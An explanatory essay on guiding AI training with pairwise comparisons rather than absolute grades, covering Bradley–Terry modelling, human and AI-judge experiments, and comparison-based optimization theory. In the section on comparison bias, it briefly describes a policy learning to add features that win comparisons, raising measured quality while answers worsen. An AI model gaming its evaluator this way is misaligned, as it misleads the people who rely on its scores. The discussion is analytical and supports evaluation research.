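# Guiding AI training by relative judgement alone

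## The question and the terms it needs

Developers train many AI systems on relative judgements, or comparisons. An evaluator, who may be a person or another AI model, picks the better of two outputs, and training makes the system more likely to produce outputs like the one picked. An absolute judgement instead grades a single output on a fixed scale or judges it against a fixed standard. Developers usually use comparisons to teach language models to answer open-ended requests, largely because people find them easier to give than absolute judgements. It is less clear how close comparisons can bring a system to good behaviour when the evaluator knows which output is better but not how good either one is.

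Suppose an evaluator has to judge two summaries of the research on whether a drug prevents migraine. One separates the large trials from the small ones and notes that two of them disagree. The other combines all the trials and states a single confident conclusion. The evaluator easily prefers the first, more careful summary. But if both summaries misreport the largest trial, the better one is still wrong, and an evaluator who has not read the trials cannot detect the error from the summaries.

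Researchers already make judgements like this in bulk. *SciArena* (2025) describes a platform where scientists ask questions about recent literature, read two AI-written answers side by side and vote for one. It collected over 20,000 votes in its first eight months. Longer work is harder to judge. In *DeepResearch RewardBench*, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) studied reports that AI agents write after searching the web, mostly 1,000 to 5,000 tokens (word fragments) long. They noted that such reports have no gold standard to check against. AI judges did better when they compared reports than when they scored them, but gaps in their knowledge still hampered them on long reports and recent events.

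### How comparisons train a model

Current practice goes back to work by Christiano, Leike and colleagues, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). They trained a policy, here a neural network that chooses a system's actions, to control simulated robots and play Atari games. A person watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of the policy's behaviour and picked the better clip, declared a tie or declined to compare them. A second network, the reward model, learned to assign scores that fit those picks. They trained the policy to maximise these scores and took new clips from its behaviour as it changed. With 900 comparisons, given in under an hour, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips, a task with no obvious way to write a reward function.

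For a language model the steps are much the same:

1. The developer samples two or more answers to each prompt, usually from the current model.
2. The evaluator compares them.
3. The developer fits a reward model to the comparisons and trains the policy against it by reinforcement learning. Alternatively, the developer skips the reward model and tunes the policy directly on pairs labelled better and worse, which is known as preference tuning. The common method, direct preference optimization (DPO), raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one, using the model's starting probabilities as a baseline.
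4. The developer samples again from the changed model and repeats.

The repetition matters because a reward model learns only about the behaviour in its training data. When Christiano and colleagues collected all their comparisons at the start of training, the policy for the game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which produced endless identical rallies. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert likewise stresses the need to collect preferences on outputs from the language model being trained or its close relatives, and mentions that Meta collected data for Llama 2 in 14 stages.

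A recent version of the loop appears in Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Every two weeks, human annotators compared answers from the latest checkpoints with answers from an anchor, another model used as a fixed opponent, on 200 to 300 prompts. Reflection used these labels to calibrate an AI judge, which made the comparisons during reinforcement learning. The judge rated each new answer on five levels, from strongly disfavoured to strongly favoured against the anchor. Reflection also tried having the judge score answers one at a time, but the scores for different answers to the same prompt covered only about a quarter of the available range, which gave the policy little to learn from. Fresh human labels were also necessary because annotators' priorities changed as the model improved. They cared most about thorough coverage in early, weak checkpoints and more about staying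 on the point in later ones.

### From choices to scores

Most reward models rest on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The Bradley–Terry model gives every output a hidden score r and turns the difference between two scores into the probability that an evaluator prefers one output to the other:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%. If A's score is higher by 1, the probability is 1 / (1 + 0.37), or about 73%. A difference of 2 gives 88% and a difference of 3 gives 95%.

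Nobody observes the scores, so the developer looks for scores that make the evaluators' choices as probable as possible. Suppose the reward model currently scores A 1 point higher than B, which implies a probability of about 0.73 that the evaluator picks A. If the evaluator does pick A, the penalty is −ln 0.73, about 0.31. If the evaluator picks B, the penalty is −ln 0.27, about 1.31, and training narrows the gap in scores or reverses it. After adjustments over many thousands of pairs, the network can score outputs that no evaluator has seen.

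A reward model has to score answers from little evidence. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, contrast reward modelling with public chatbot league tables, one of which ranked 130 models from more than 1.7 million comparisons. In a typical training set, each answer is compared with only one other answer, once. That single result gives almost no information about the answer's score, so the reward model must infer the score from features the answer shares with others.

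### Order, size and level

A judgement about quality can contain three kinds of knowledge: order (which output is better), size (how much better it is), and level (where an output stands relative to an acceptability threshold). Nobody should use an output below that threshold, however it ranks. The table gives three possible sets of true quality scores for the same three summaries, with the threshold at 70.

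| | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 | Fit to use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | 62 | 60 | 20 | none |
| Case B | 62 | 22 | 20 | none |
| Case C | 92 | 90 | 50 | outputs 1 and 2 |

The order is the same in every case, so anyone who must pick one summary picks output 1. Cases A and B differ in the size of the gap between outputs. If output 1 took a week longer to produce than output 2, the extra week improved the summary very little in case A and a great deal in case B. Cases A and C have the same order and the same gaps, but in case A the right decision is to use none of the summaries.

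An evaluator who always picks the better output, and reports only the pick, supplies ordinal information, which gives the order of the candidates but not the distances between them. Such picks determine the scores only up to an increasing transformation. The scores 62, 60 and 20 could become 3, 2 and 1, or 1,000, 999 and −5, without changing any pick. For some purposes, the order is enough. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model that ranks answers correctly will select the same best answer whatever units it uses.

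The Bradley–Terry model gets more information from comparisons by assuming that how often evaluators choose one output over another reflects the size of the difference between them. Suppose evaluators prefer output 1 to output 2 in 55 comparisons out of 100, and output 1 to output 3 in 95 out of 100. Applying the formula in reverse gives gaps of 0.2 and 2.9. These gaps are cardinal information, meaning they measure how much better one candidate is than another in units that can be compared across cases. Recovering them depends on evaluators making mistakes. If output 1 had won all 100 comparisons against each rival, the two records would be identical and would not show any difference between the gaps. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) showed this formally for sequences of actions in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. Even with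 unlimited data, error-free comparisons reveal only ordinal information, while comparisons with errors of the Bradley–Terry form also reveal cardinal information. They caution that the result depends heavily on that exact form of error.

There are reasons to doubt that real evaluators err in that form. Sun and colleagues give one set of assumptions that leads to the formula: each output has a single true value, each annotator adds a personal bias to it, and the differences between biases follow the logistic, a particular bell-shaped curve. With a normal curve instead, the order stays the same but the sizes of the gaps change. The same 55 and 95 wins then make the larger gap about 13 times the smaller one, compared with nearly 15 times under Bradley–Terry.

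That discrepancy is mild. A worse one arises when some faults are easier to see than others. A summary with a glaring typo might lose to the same summary without the typo 95 times in 100, while a summary with an invented citation might lose only 55 times in 100 because few evaluators look citations up. The Bradley–Terry scores would then make the typo look like a much more serious fault than the invented citation.

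There may be no set of scores that matches the observed frequencies. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that the fit is then the closest pattern that Bradley–Terry can express, with more weight on pairs that appear more often in the data. The scores therefore depend partly on which pairs the developer happened to compare.

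The formula uses only the differences between scores, not their level, so adding a constant to every score changes no prediction. Adding 30 to each score in case A gives case C, so no number of Bradley–Terry comparisons among these outputs could distinguish three unusable summaries from two good ones and a poor one. Developers set the zero point by convention. Christiano and colleagues shifted their rewards to average zero. Reflection AI reports Beam's conversational quality on the Elo scale, a rescaled Bradley–Terry score familiar from chess, and assigned 1,000 points to a rival model, GLM 5.2. Beam's rating of about 1,044 corresponds to winning 56.5% of comparisons against that rival, and human raters preferred Beam 56.3% of the time. The scale predicted the raters' choices very well, but it does not measure whether either model's answers were good enough for a given use.

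The same holds for a single pair. Lambert points out that the chosen answer in preference data is often not correct, only better than the alternatives shown, and that a model can still learn from pairs in which every answer is wrong. Some platforms let evaluators report this problem. *Deep Research Comparator* (2025), which covers research reports, and *LitReview Arena* (2026), which had 105 annotators with experience of writing AI papers judge literature reviews, both let evaluators choose one output, the other, a tie, or "both bad". "Both bad" is an absolute judgement made within a comparison, and it helps only if the evaluator can recognise a bad output without a better one beside it, which the evaluator of the migraine summaries could not do.

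### The practical case for comparing

Paul Christiano, the lead author of the 2017 paper, gives his reasons for preferring comparisons in *Optimizing with comparisons*, an essay on Arbital. The first is that comparing two options feels much easier than rating one. When he is asked to rate an action between 0 and 1, his answer depends on what the system is capable of and what else it could have done, and he often has no sense of how good an option is in isolation.

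The essay also argues that a system has an incentive to make small improvements only if slightly better outputs receive slightly higher ratings, so the rater must be sensitive to fine differences. The rater must also be extremely consistent, or random variation in the ratings will hide those differences. Christiano sees these two demands as in tension. Even a rater who is right on average can put outputs in the wrong order if the ratings are noisy. For example, if outputs 1 and 2 in case A have true scores of 62 and 60, and each is rated separately with an independent random error that has a standard deviation of 5 points, the ratings will misorder them about 39% of the time. Someone who looks at both together can judge the difference directly, and any error that affects both outputs equally cancels out.

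Christiano expects the advantage to be greatest early in training, when all the outputs are poor. In the essay, he calls human feedback the most important application and describes the design that the 2017 paper used, which is to learn to predict which of two outputs a person would prefer and then train the system on those predictions. He also argues that if such training settles, it settles on behaviour that no alternative reliably beats.

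Much of this is introspection, and experiments are needed to test whether people compare more accurately than they grade. The 2017 paper gives the same motive, reporting that people found it much easier to be consistent in comparisons than in scores. Another of its results does not depend on human ability, because the researchers replaced the person with a program that knew the true reward. They trained reward models on either the program's comparisons or its exact scores. Comparisons worked much better in the simulated robot tasks, probably because the scores varied so widely in scale that they were hard for a network to predict. In the Atari games, neither format was consistently better.

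Christiano's first reason for using comparisons is also a reason for caution. An evaluator whose ratings change with the alternatives on offer can't reliably judge how good something is in absolute terms, and asking for comparisons avoids that weakness without fixing it.

Relative judgement can be enough to train a system towards good behaviour only if three conditions hold. The comparisons must be accurate, meaning that the evaluator usually picks the better output. The optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the policy, must be able to improve the policy using only verdicts of "better" and "worse". And the comparisons must reflect everything that matters, including qualities the evaluator does not notice and whether the winner is fit to use. Switching to grades would fix only some failures of these conditions. An evaluator who has not read the migraine trials will miss the misreported result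 whether grading or comparing. But comparisons inherently lack a threshold for acceptability, which grades would supply if the evaluator could give them.

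## Do people and models compare more accurately than they grade?

The case for comparisons rests on the claim that people can judge which of two things is better more accurately than they can judge how good either one is. Experiments with people mostly support this, though the size of the advantage varies widely between tasks. The evidence for AI judges is mixed, and comparing sometimes makes their judgements worse.

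### Thurstone's law

The idea is about a century old. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), the psychologist L. L. Thurstone set out a way to measure qualities that have no physical unit, such as the excellence of schoolwork. Thurstone assumed that an item does not make the same impression on an observer every time. Its impressions vary around an average, following a normal curve, and that average is the item's position on the scale. An observer who compares A with B gets one impression of each and picks the higher. If the averages are far apart, A wins almost every time. If they are close, B often wins by chance. The frequency of A's wins therefore shows how far apart the two items are:

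S(A) − S(B) = z × √(σ(A)² + σ(B)² − 2rσ(A)σ(B))

Here S is an item's average impression, σ is the spread of its impressions, and r is the correlation between the impressions the two items make in the same comparison. z converts how often A wins into standard deviations of the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes 1. Researchers usually assume equal spreads and no correlation. This simple version is the normal-curve alternative to the Bradley–Terry model, which it predates by 25 years.

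The correlation makes comparisons more accurate. Suppose the two averages are 1 unit apart and each item's impressions have a spread of 1. If the impressions vary independently, A wins 76% of comparisons. If r is 0.5, much of the variation moves both impressions up or down together, and A wins 84%.

An evaluator's private standard, meaning how harshly they judge, is one thing that shifts their impressions of both outputs together. Suppose two summaries differ by 5 points in true quality on a 100-point scale. Graders differ in harshness with a standard deviation of 10 points, and each grade also contains a random error with a standard deviation of 5 points. If different people grade the two summaries, the grades put them in the wrong order about 38% of the time. If one person grades both, that person's harshness cancels out and the order is wrong about 24% of the time. A comparison always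 has this benefit, because one evaluator sees both outputs. Grading has the same benefit when one person grades both outputs in the same sitting, so private standards alone cannot explain why comparing would be more accurate than that kind of grading.

Comparison doesn't cancel every bias. An evaluator's general harshness affects both summaries equally, but a tendency to overvalue length favours the longer one whether the evaluator is comparing or grading.

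### Experiments with people

*When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014) reports seven experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. In each experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 100 participants to one of two versions of the same questions. Some participants gave a number, such as the age of a person in a photograph. Others saw the questions in pairs and picked the item with the higher number. To measure both groups the same way, the researchers turned the numbers into choices by comparing each participant's answers to consecutive questions, counting a tie as half an error.

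| Task | Error when comparing | Error when scoring | Median time comparing | Median time scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Relevance of image search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |
| Quality of advertising taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
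| Number of misspelled words | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |

The taglines and search results had no right answers, so for those two tasks the figures show how often participants disagreed with one another. Comparing gave better results than grading in every task and took less time. Differences in participants' private standards do not explain the gap, because each pair of numbers came from a single participant. Shah and colleagues suggest that people do not compare two items by grading each and then checking which grade is higher.

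The advantage of comparing also depended on the task. Participants who estimated distances in numbers ordered them about as accurately as guessing would (50%), while those who compared distances were right 83% of the time. People evidently knew something about the distances that they could not express as numbers. With misspellings, both groups were close to guessing. A reader who doesn't notice a misspelled word misses it in either format, though the people who compared also spent much less time and may have read less carefully. The misreported trial in the migraine summaries resembles the misspellings more than the distances.

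Comparisons can produce fewer errors per answer than scores and still give worse estimates of quality, because a choice between two items carries much less information than a score out of 100. Shah and colleagues analysed this trade-off mathematically, using Thurstone's model for comparisons and assuming normally distributed error in scores. In both formats, the squared error of the estimates is inversely proportional to the number of judgements, so the better format is the one with less noise, after allowing for how little information each comparison provides. Comparisons do worse when items are so far apart in quality that one nearly always wins.

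They advise trying both formats on a few items with known answers. Developers can do that for arithmetic or factual questions, but it is much harder for the open-ended work where they most often use comparisons.

Research on how people rate themselves and others points to the same conclusion. In *Is It All Relative?*, Goffin and Olson (2011) reviewed this research and argued that rating people relative to others tends to predict outside measures, such as job performance, better than absolute ratings do. However, many of these relative ratings place a person on a scale against a group, which gives the researcher more information than a choice between two people would.

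### Reliable rankings of schoolwork

Essays are closer to what language models produce. In comparative judgement, a method of school assessment, teachers repeatedly choose the better of two pieces of work, and a statistical model such as Bradley–Terry turns their choices into a score for each piece. *A Meta-Analysis on the Reliability of Comparative Judgement* (Verhavert, Bouwer and colleagues, 2019) combined the results of 49 such assessments. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from consistent differences between pieces of work rather than chance. Reaching a reliability of 0.70 took 10 to 14 comparisons per piece, and reaching 0.90 took 26 to 37.

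Those numbers are much higher than is usual in AI training. Sun and colleagues point out that a typical dataset compares each answer with one other answer, once. School rankings are reliable largely because they pool many judgements, so their reliability is a poor guide to how far to trust a single one.

In *Critiquing the Rationales for Using Comparative Judgement*, Kelly, Richardson and Isaacs (2022) question the two usual arguments for the method, which are that people are better at relative than at absolute judgement and that the combined view of expert judges is valid in itself. The paper argues that the literature treats the psychology superficially and that using expert judges does not by itself make an assessment valid. Scores are valid if they measure the quality they are meant to measure, and reliable scores may not. If every teacher favours longer essays, their judgements will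 agree and the scores will be very reliable, but the ranking will partly reflect length. Collecting more comparisons would make the ranking more precise without removing that bias.

### Lawyers and long answers

Something close to this happened in a recent test on legal work. In *JUDGMENTBENCH*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write answers to 30 tasks of the sort large law firms handle. They produced three levels of quality by instructing the model to be excellent, good or intermediate in six respects, including precision, completeness and the handling of ambiguity. The judges were 51 practising lawyers with a median of 10 years' experience. For each task, a lawyer either compared the three answers in pairs or scored each one against a rubric, here an expert-written list of points to award or deduct.

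The higher-level answer won 66.9% of the 1,530 comparisons. The 1,539 rubric scores favoured it 54.2% of the time, hardly better than the 50% expected from guessing. A comparison took a median of 1.9 minutes and a rubric score 4.7. The gap in accuracy widened when the researchers pooled the judgements for each task. The average rank correlation with the intended order was then 0.91 for comparisons and 0.15 for rubrics. Pooling explains much of the high correlation for comparisons, because each pair of levels on each task received about 17 of them, and if each is independently right 67% of the time, the majority is right more than nine times in ten.

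The experiment's two ways of collecting expert opinion differ in more than format. A lawyer using a rubric assesses points that someone chose in advance, while a lawyer comparing answers can consider anything. On individual rubric criteria, about three-quarters of the contrasts between quality levels were ties, so these rubrics may not have covered what distinguished the answers. An overall grade given without a rubric might have done better, but the lawyers did not give one.

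Length is a more serious problem, because the higher-level answer was also the longer one in 99.3% of the comparisons. Yang and colleagues therefore took 300 pairs that 12 of the lawyers had already judged, regenerated the weaker answer to make it longer than the excellent one, and asked the same lawyers to judge again. The excellent answer's win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. Assuming that being longer helps an answer as much as being shorter hurts it, the researchers attribute about two-thirds of the original advantage over chance to length. On that assumption, the excellent answers would win about 57% of comparisons if lengths were balanced.

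Some of that preference may be reasonable, since a longer legal analysis often covers more, and the regenerated answers may have improved in substance. But if the intended order is right and the 43.7% rate held up, polling more lawyers would increase confidence in the wrong order. Grading might have the same weakness, but the follow-up collected only comparisons, so it cannot show whether lawyers using rubrics would have been less swayed by the longer answers.

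### AI judges and tied scores

AI judges benefit from comparing because they give many answers the same score when they grade, a problem that has little to do with private standards. Reflection AI ran into a version of it when its judge's separate scores covered only a quarter of the range. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) measured how much such ties hurt the choice of the best answer. It used 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a public platform where people vote on chatbots' answers, with four answers to each prompt. GPT-5 scored every answer from 0 to 100, and the highest-scoring answer was chosen.

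GPT-5 used only about 20 distinct scores and gave both answers the same score in two-thirds of the pairs. Choosing by score achieved 21% of the improvement that a perfect choice would have made over a random one. Among answers to the same prompt, where the choice is made, GPT-5's scores had a correlation of 0.27 with the reference scores. The usual check measures the correlation across all answers, which was 0.47, but much of that came from recognising which prompts tended to get good answers.

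Landesberg then had GPT-5 compare 7,000 pairs of answers directly. Ties fell from 59.8% to 3.9%, and the share of the possible gain rose from 21.1% to 61.2%. The sample included 500 easy pairs with a deliberately bad answer, which raised the totals. More tellingly, GPT-5 could detect differences that its own scores didn't show. When it directly compared answers that it had scored equally but the reference scores had not, it picked the right one 78.5% of the time.

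Comparing lost its advantage in a stricter test, in which Landesberg had the judge compare all six possible pairs among four answers and chose the overall winner. GPT-4.1-mini captured 12.3% of the possible gain this way, compared with 26.2% when it scored each answer separately. GPT-5 captured 68.6% by comparing and 79.8% by scoring. Comparing also used more than twice as many tokens. The samples were small, at 100 and 40 prompts, but the results rule out the simple advice that an AI judge should always compare.

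Averaging several scores for each answer can also reduce ties, without switching from grading to comparison. On 500 prompts, averaging five separate scores cut ties for first place from 99% of prompts to 29%. The judge then picked the best answer 51.4% of the time, up only slightly from 48.4%, so most of the broken ties did not lead to a better choice.

The benefit of comparing also depends on what the judge has to assess. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (Kumar, Vold and colleagues, 2026) studied models that answer personal questions. It described a reply's persona on two scales, how comforting or challenging the reply is and how well it supports the person's own informed choice. Two AI judges either rated each reply separately on these scales or compared it directly with a human reply to the same situation. Across 300 situations with six replies each, the two judges'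 preferences correlated at 0.71 with direct comparison and 0.36 with separate ratings.

For quality, however, comparing replies worked about as well as scoring them separately. Kumar and colleagues trained one model on replies that a judge had selected by comparing their quality, and another on replies selected by separate quality scores. In truthfulness and accountability, the models improved by 0.31 and 0.32 points respectively on a seven-point scale according to one judge, and by 0.24 and 0.26 according to the other. Each figure comes from a single training run. Perhaps "how challenging is this?" has no clear meaning without another reply for comparison, while the quality questions were specific enough to answer for one reply alone. The correlations for persona also show only that the judges agreed with each other, and they could have made the same mistake.

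### When comparing strengthens a bias

Putting two answers side by side makes their differences easier to see, including differences that should not matter. *The Comparative Trap* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2024) reports that AI judges favour long answers and an authoritative tone, and do so more strongly when they compare answers than when they grade them one at a time. A judge comparing two answers can choose by the most obvious difference without considering how well either meets the request, as it would have to when grading a single answer.

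In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) altered answers by adding features that an AI judge tends to like but that do not make an answer better. The additions reversed about 35% of the judge's comparisons and only 9% of the preferences implied by its absolute scores. The scores may be more stable partly because they are coarser, since a judge that gives most answers the same few grades will seldom reverse itself, even for a good reason. The reversed comparisons are still a problem for training because, as Tripathi and colleagues warn, a model can learn to add whatever features win comparisons, which raises its measured quality while its answers get worse.

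This result is in tension with Landesberg's. Comparison made GPT-5 more sensitive to small differences in quality, but the same sensitivity lets an irrelevant feature decide between outputs of similar quality. Which effect is larger depends on whether the outputs differ mainly in quality or in presentation. Training can change which effect is larger, because a policy that learns from the verdicts also learns which kinds of presentation win.

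### Choosing between research proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested AI judges on proposals for AI safety research, where nobody can look up the right answer. Ten researchers scored 135 AI-written proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher was strongly confident and scored the two at least 2 points apart on a five-point scale. Other researchers' scores favoured the same proposal an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researcher 60% of the time. No other model did clearly better than guessing, which would score between about 40% and 60% on a test of this size.

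Comparing proposals in pairs hardly improved Fable 5's accuracy. It identified the right preference 60% of the time in pairs and 58% of the time when its preference was inferred from separate scores. More reasoning made a much bigger difference, since those figures were 48% and 46% when the model reasoned less. Comparison also introduced an error of its own, because reversing the order of two proposals shifted some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, although they were instructed not to. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question.

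The researchers found the task hard as well. Before discussion, and without filtering for confidence, their preferences matched other researchers' only 53% of the time. The 77% figure comes from cases chosen for being clear. A commenter on the *TASTE* post on the forum LessWrong calculated that the researchers had about 10 minutes per proposal, including discussion, and doubted that this was enough to form a considered opinion. The researchers' preferences also came from their scores, so the benchmark does not show whether direct comparison would have helped them.

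Comparing is easier than grading when the evaluator can already perceive the difference and only has trouble putting a number on it, as with the distances between cities or GPT-5's tied scores. It is as hard as grading when the difference depends on something the evaluator would have to check or predict. The result of the migraine trial has to be checked, for example, and a judge deciding which of two research proposals will be more useful has to predict how both will go.

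## How fast an optimizer can improve using only "better" or "worse"

Even an evaluator who always picks the better output gives the optimizer only one bit of information per comparison. If improvement took too many comparisons, relative judgement would be of little use for training. Optimization theorists study how many comparisons are needed using a comparison oracle, which identifies only which of two points has the better value. A point is one setting of whatever the optimizer can adjust, such as the strength of a lens or the parameters of a neural network. A function called the objective gives each point its value, which the optimizer never sees. By convention, lower values are better, so the optimizer looks for the objective's minimum.

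*Query Complexity of Derivative-Free Optimization* (Jamieson, Nowak and Recht, 2012) gives the example of fitting prescription lenses. The optician swaps lenses and asks "better or worse?", and the patient never has to say how sharp the letters look.

### Searching along a line

With one quantity to adjust, comparisons find the best value quickly. Suppose the best lens lies somewhere in a range of 4 dioptres (the unit of lens strength), and vision gets steadily sharper up to the best strength and steadily worse beyond it. With the ends of the range labelled 0 and 1, golden-section search first compares the points 0.382 and 0.618. If 0.382 is better, the search discards everything above 0.618, because if the best strength were there, 0.618 would have been better than 0.382. The point 0.382 is now 61.8% of the way along the remaining interval, so the next comparison can reuse it and needs only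 one new point, at 0.236.

Each comparison shrinks the interval to 0.618 of its length. Six comparisons shrink it to about 0.22 dioptres, and 15 shrink it to less than a thousandth of its original length.

A search could do this faster by comparing two almost identical points near the middle of the interval. The result would show which way the objective slopes there, so each comparison would halve the interval, and 10 comparisons would be enough to narrow it to a thousandth of its original length. But the evaluator would have to tell almost identical points apart. Golden-section search eventually has the same difficulty, because values barely change near a smooth minimum. If the objective is a parabola, moving a thousandth of the range away from the minimum raises the value only a millionth as much as moving the whole range away.

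### A gradient's direction without its length

Neural networks can have billions of parameters, and most methods for training them rely on the gradient, which lists the slope of the objective with respect to each parameter. The gradient points in the direction in which the objective rises fastest, and its length is how steeply the objective rises in that direction.

Comparisons can reveal the gradient's direction. Suppose raising the first of two parameters worsens the objective at a rate of 4 per unit, and raising the second worsens it at a rate of 3. Raising each parameter slightly on its own and comparing the result with the current point shows that both slopes are positive. To find their ratio, the optimizer raises the second parameter by a tiny amount and lowers the first by b times that amount. The objective then changes at a rate of 3 − 4b, so the answer flips from "worse" to "better"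 when b passes 0.75. The optimizer can approximate that value by halving the range of possible b with each comparison. This gives the ratio of the slopes, 4 to 3, which fixes the direction. But slopes of 40 and 30 would have produced the same answers, so the gradient's length remains unknown.

Richtárik and Mahran (2026) use a routine of this kind in *Near-Optimal Smooth Convex Optimization with a Comparison Oracle*. It finds the sign of every slope, runs a tournament to find one of the steepest, and measures the others against it. By their formula, finding the direction to within about 0.3 degrees for 1,000 parameters takes 17,983 comparisons, or about 18 per parameter. There is little room to improve on this, because Scheinberg and Xiong (2026) proved in *Function-free Optimization via Comparison Oracles* that the number of comparisons must grow at least in proportion to the number of parameters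 times the logarithm of the accuracy required.

Scheinberg and Xiong also draw three objectives that rank every pair of points the same way: a smooth-sided cone, a surface that flattens out with distance from the centre, and one with a sudden jump. A method that uses only comparisons would take the same path on each.

Ordinary gradient descent takes longer steps where the slope is steeper, so it slows down as it approaches a minimum. A comparison method doesn't measure the gradient's length, so it has to find a good step size by trial. It also can't directly detect when the slope is almost zero, which is the usual signal to stop.

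### Almost as fast as with exact values

Richtárik and Mahran's main result is that these handicaps slow an optimizer surprisingly little if the objective is smooth and convex. A convex objective is bowl-shaped, meaning a straight line between any two points on its graph never dips below the graph. It may have a flat bottom, but it has no separate valleys where a search could get stuck.

Two quantities describe how hard the problem is. The first, d, is the number of parameters. The second measures the accuracy required:

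A = LR² / ε

Here L is the limit on how quickly the gradient can change from place to place, R is the limit on the distance from the starting point to a minimum, and ε is the error in the objective that the user will accept. The starting error is at most LR²/2, so A = 1,000 means cutting the largest possible starting error by a factor of 500.

The method repeats the following steps:

1. It estimates the gradient's direction at the current point. It represents that direction as an arrow of length 1 and adds it to a running sum of all the earlier arrows, called the memory.
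2. In the line search, it looks for the best point straight downhill from the current one, and keeps that point if it is an improvement.
3. In the plane search, it takes the plane that contains the starting point, the new point and the direction of the memory. It looks for the best point in that plane and again keeps the better of the old and new points.

After about 10√A rounds, the method returns its latest point.

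The line search guarantees progress in every round, and more where the slope is steep. The plane search stops later rounds from undoing earlier ones. At the lowest point of a plane, no move within the plane helps, so the gradient there is at right angles to the plane and therefore to the memory, which is the running sum of arrows from earlier rounds. Adding arrows at right angles to the sum makes it grow slowly. If each arrow has length 1, the sum has length 10 after 100 rounds, whereas 100 arrows pointing the same way would give a length of 100.

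This slow growth limits how large the error can remain. Because the objective is convex, every arrow points partly along the line from the minimum to the starting point, and this part is larger when the error is large compared with the slope. If the error stayed high, these parts would soon add up to more than the length of the memory allows. When the searches are exact, the error after K rounds is at most 2LR²/K², so doubling the number of rounds cuts this limit to a quarter. Comparisons make the searches slightly inexact, but Richtárik and Mahran proved that the limit still shrinks at the same rate, with a larger constant.

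Most of the comparisons in each round are used to find the direction, which takes roughly d comparisons times a logarithmic factor. The total is therefore of order d√A, up to logarithms. An earlier comparison method, which simply moved in the estimated downhill direction, needed order dA. For A = 10,000, the new method needs about a hundredth as many comparisons, ignoring constants and logarithms.

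When A is between 32 and d², a known lower bound shows that methods that see the exact value of every point also need order d√A values. Two exact values are enough to answer a comparison, so a method that uses only comparisons can't be much faster. In this range, seeing exact values instead of comparisons would reduce the number of queries by at most a logarithmic factor.

Richtárik and Mahran note that an automated system found nearly the same bound at about the same time. *LongTails* (Tyurin and Pham, 2026) describes this system, in which AI agents search for faster optimization methods and use Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, to prove how fast those methods are.

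The theorem's weak point is how accurate the comparisons must be. When A is 100, the acceptable error is LR²/100, but the plane search has to come within about 5 × 10⁻²³ LR² of the best value. No human or AI judge could tell apart points that close in value. Richtárik and Mahran warn that even ordinary computer arithmetic may not be precise enough.

Their method tolerates mistakes if every answer, however close the two points, is correct with at least some fixed probability p above one half. It repeats each comparison many times and takes the majority answer. To keep the chance of any wrong majority below 1% over a run of a million comparisons, it needs about 60 repetitions of each comparison if p is 0.9 and about 920 if p is 0.6. This works only if the evaluator's errors are independent across repetitions. If the evaluator makes the same mistake every time, the answers will all agree and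 all be wrong.

### When close comparisons become coin flips

Real evaluators are less reliable when two candidates are close. Jamieson and colleagues model this by assuming that the probability of a correct answer is at least

1/2 + min(δ₀, μ|f(x) − f(y)|^(κ−1))

In this formula, f(x) and f(y) are the values of the two points, μ sets how sensitive the evaluator is, and δ₀ caps the guaranteed advantage over guessing. The exponent κ determines how that advantage changes as the two values get closer. If κ = 1, it stays the same however small the difference, and if κ = 2, it shrinks in proportion to the difference.

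Both Thurstone's model and the Bradley–Terry model correspond to κ = 2. Under Bradley–Terry, a difference of 0.04 in hidden score means the better output wins 51% of the time. Distinguishing 51% from 50% with reasonable confidence takes about 10,000 comparisons. Detecting a difference in score one-tenth as large takes about a million.

Jamieson and colleagues worked out how this affects optimization when the objective is strongly convex, meaning it curves upwards at least as sharply as some parabola in every direction. Their method picks a parameter at random, searches along it, and repeats each comparison until the answer is clear. With κ = 1, the error falls exponentially, roughly as e^(−c√(T/d)) after T comparisons, where c is a constant. With κ = 2, no method can guarantee an error below order √(d/T), so reducing this limit tenfold takes a hundred times as many comparisons. The error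 bound for their method shrinks at the same rate as T grows, but is larger by a factor of about d.

If every grade contains an independent random error, no method using grades can guarantee an error below order √(d/T) either. Near the minimum, the differences between points are small compared with the errors in the grades, so an optimizer has to average many grades to detect them. Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many judgements, with grades or comparisons. A comparison discards the size of the noisy difference, but that size is mostly noise when the points are close. With normally distributed errors, an optimizer that sees only which of two noisy grades is higher needs about 1.6 times as many pairs as one that sees both grades. This ratio does not grow as the search becomes more precise.

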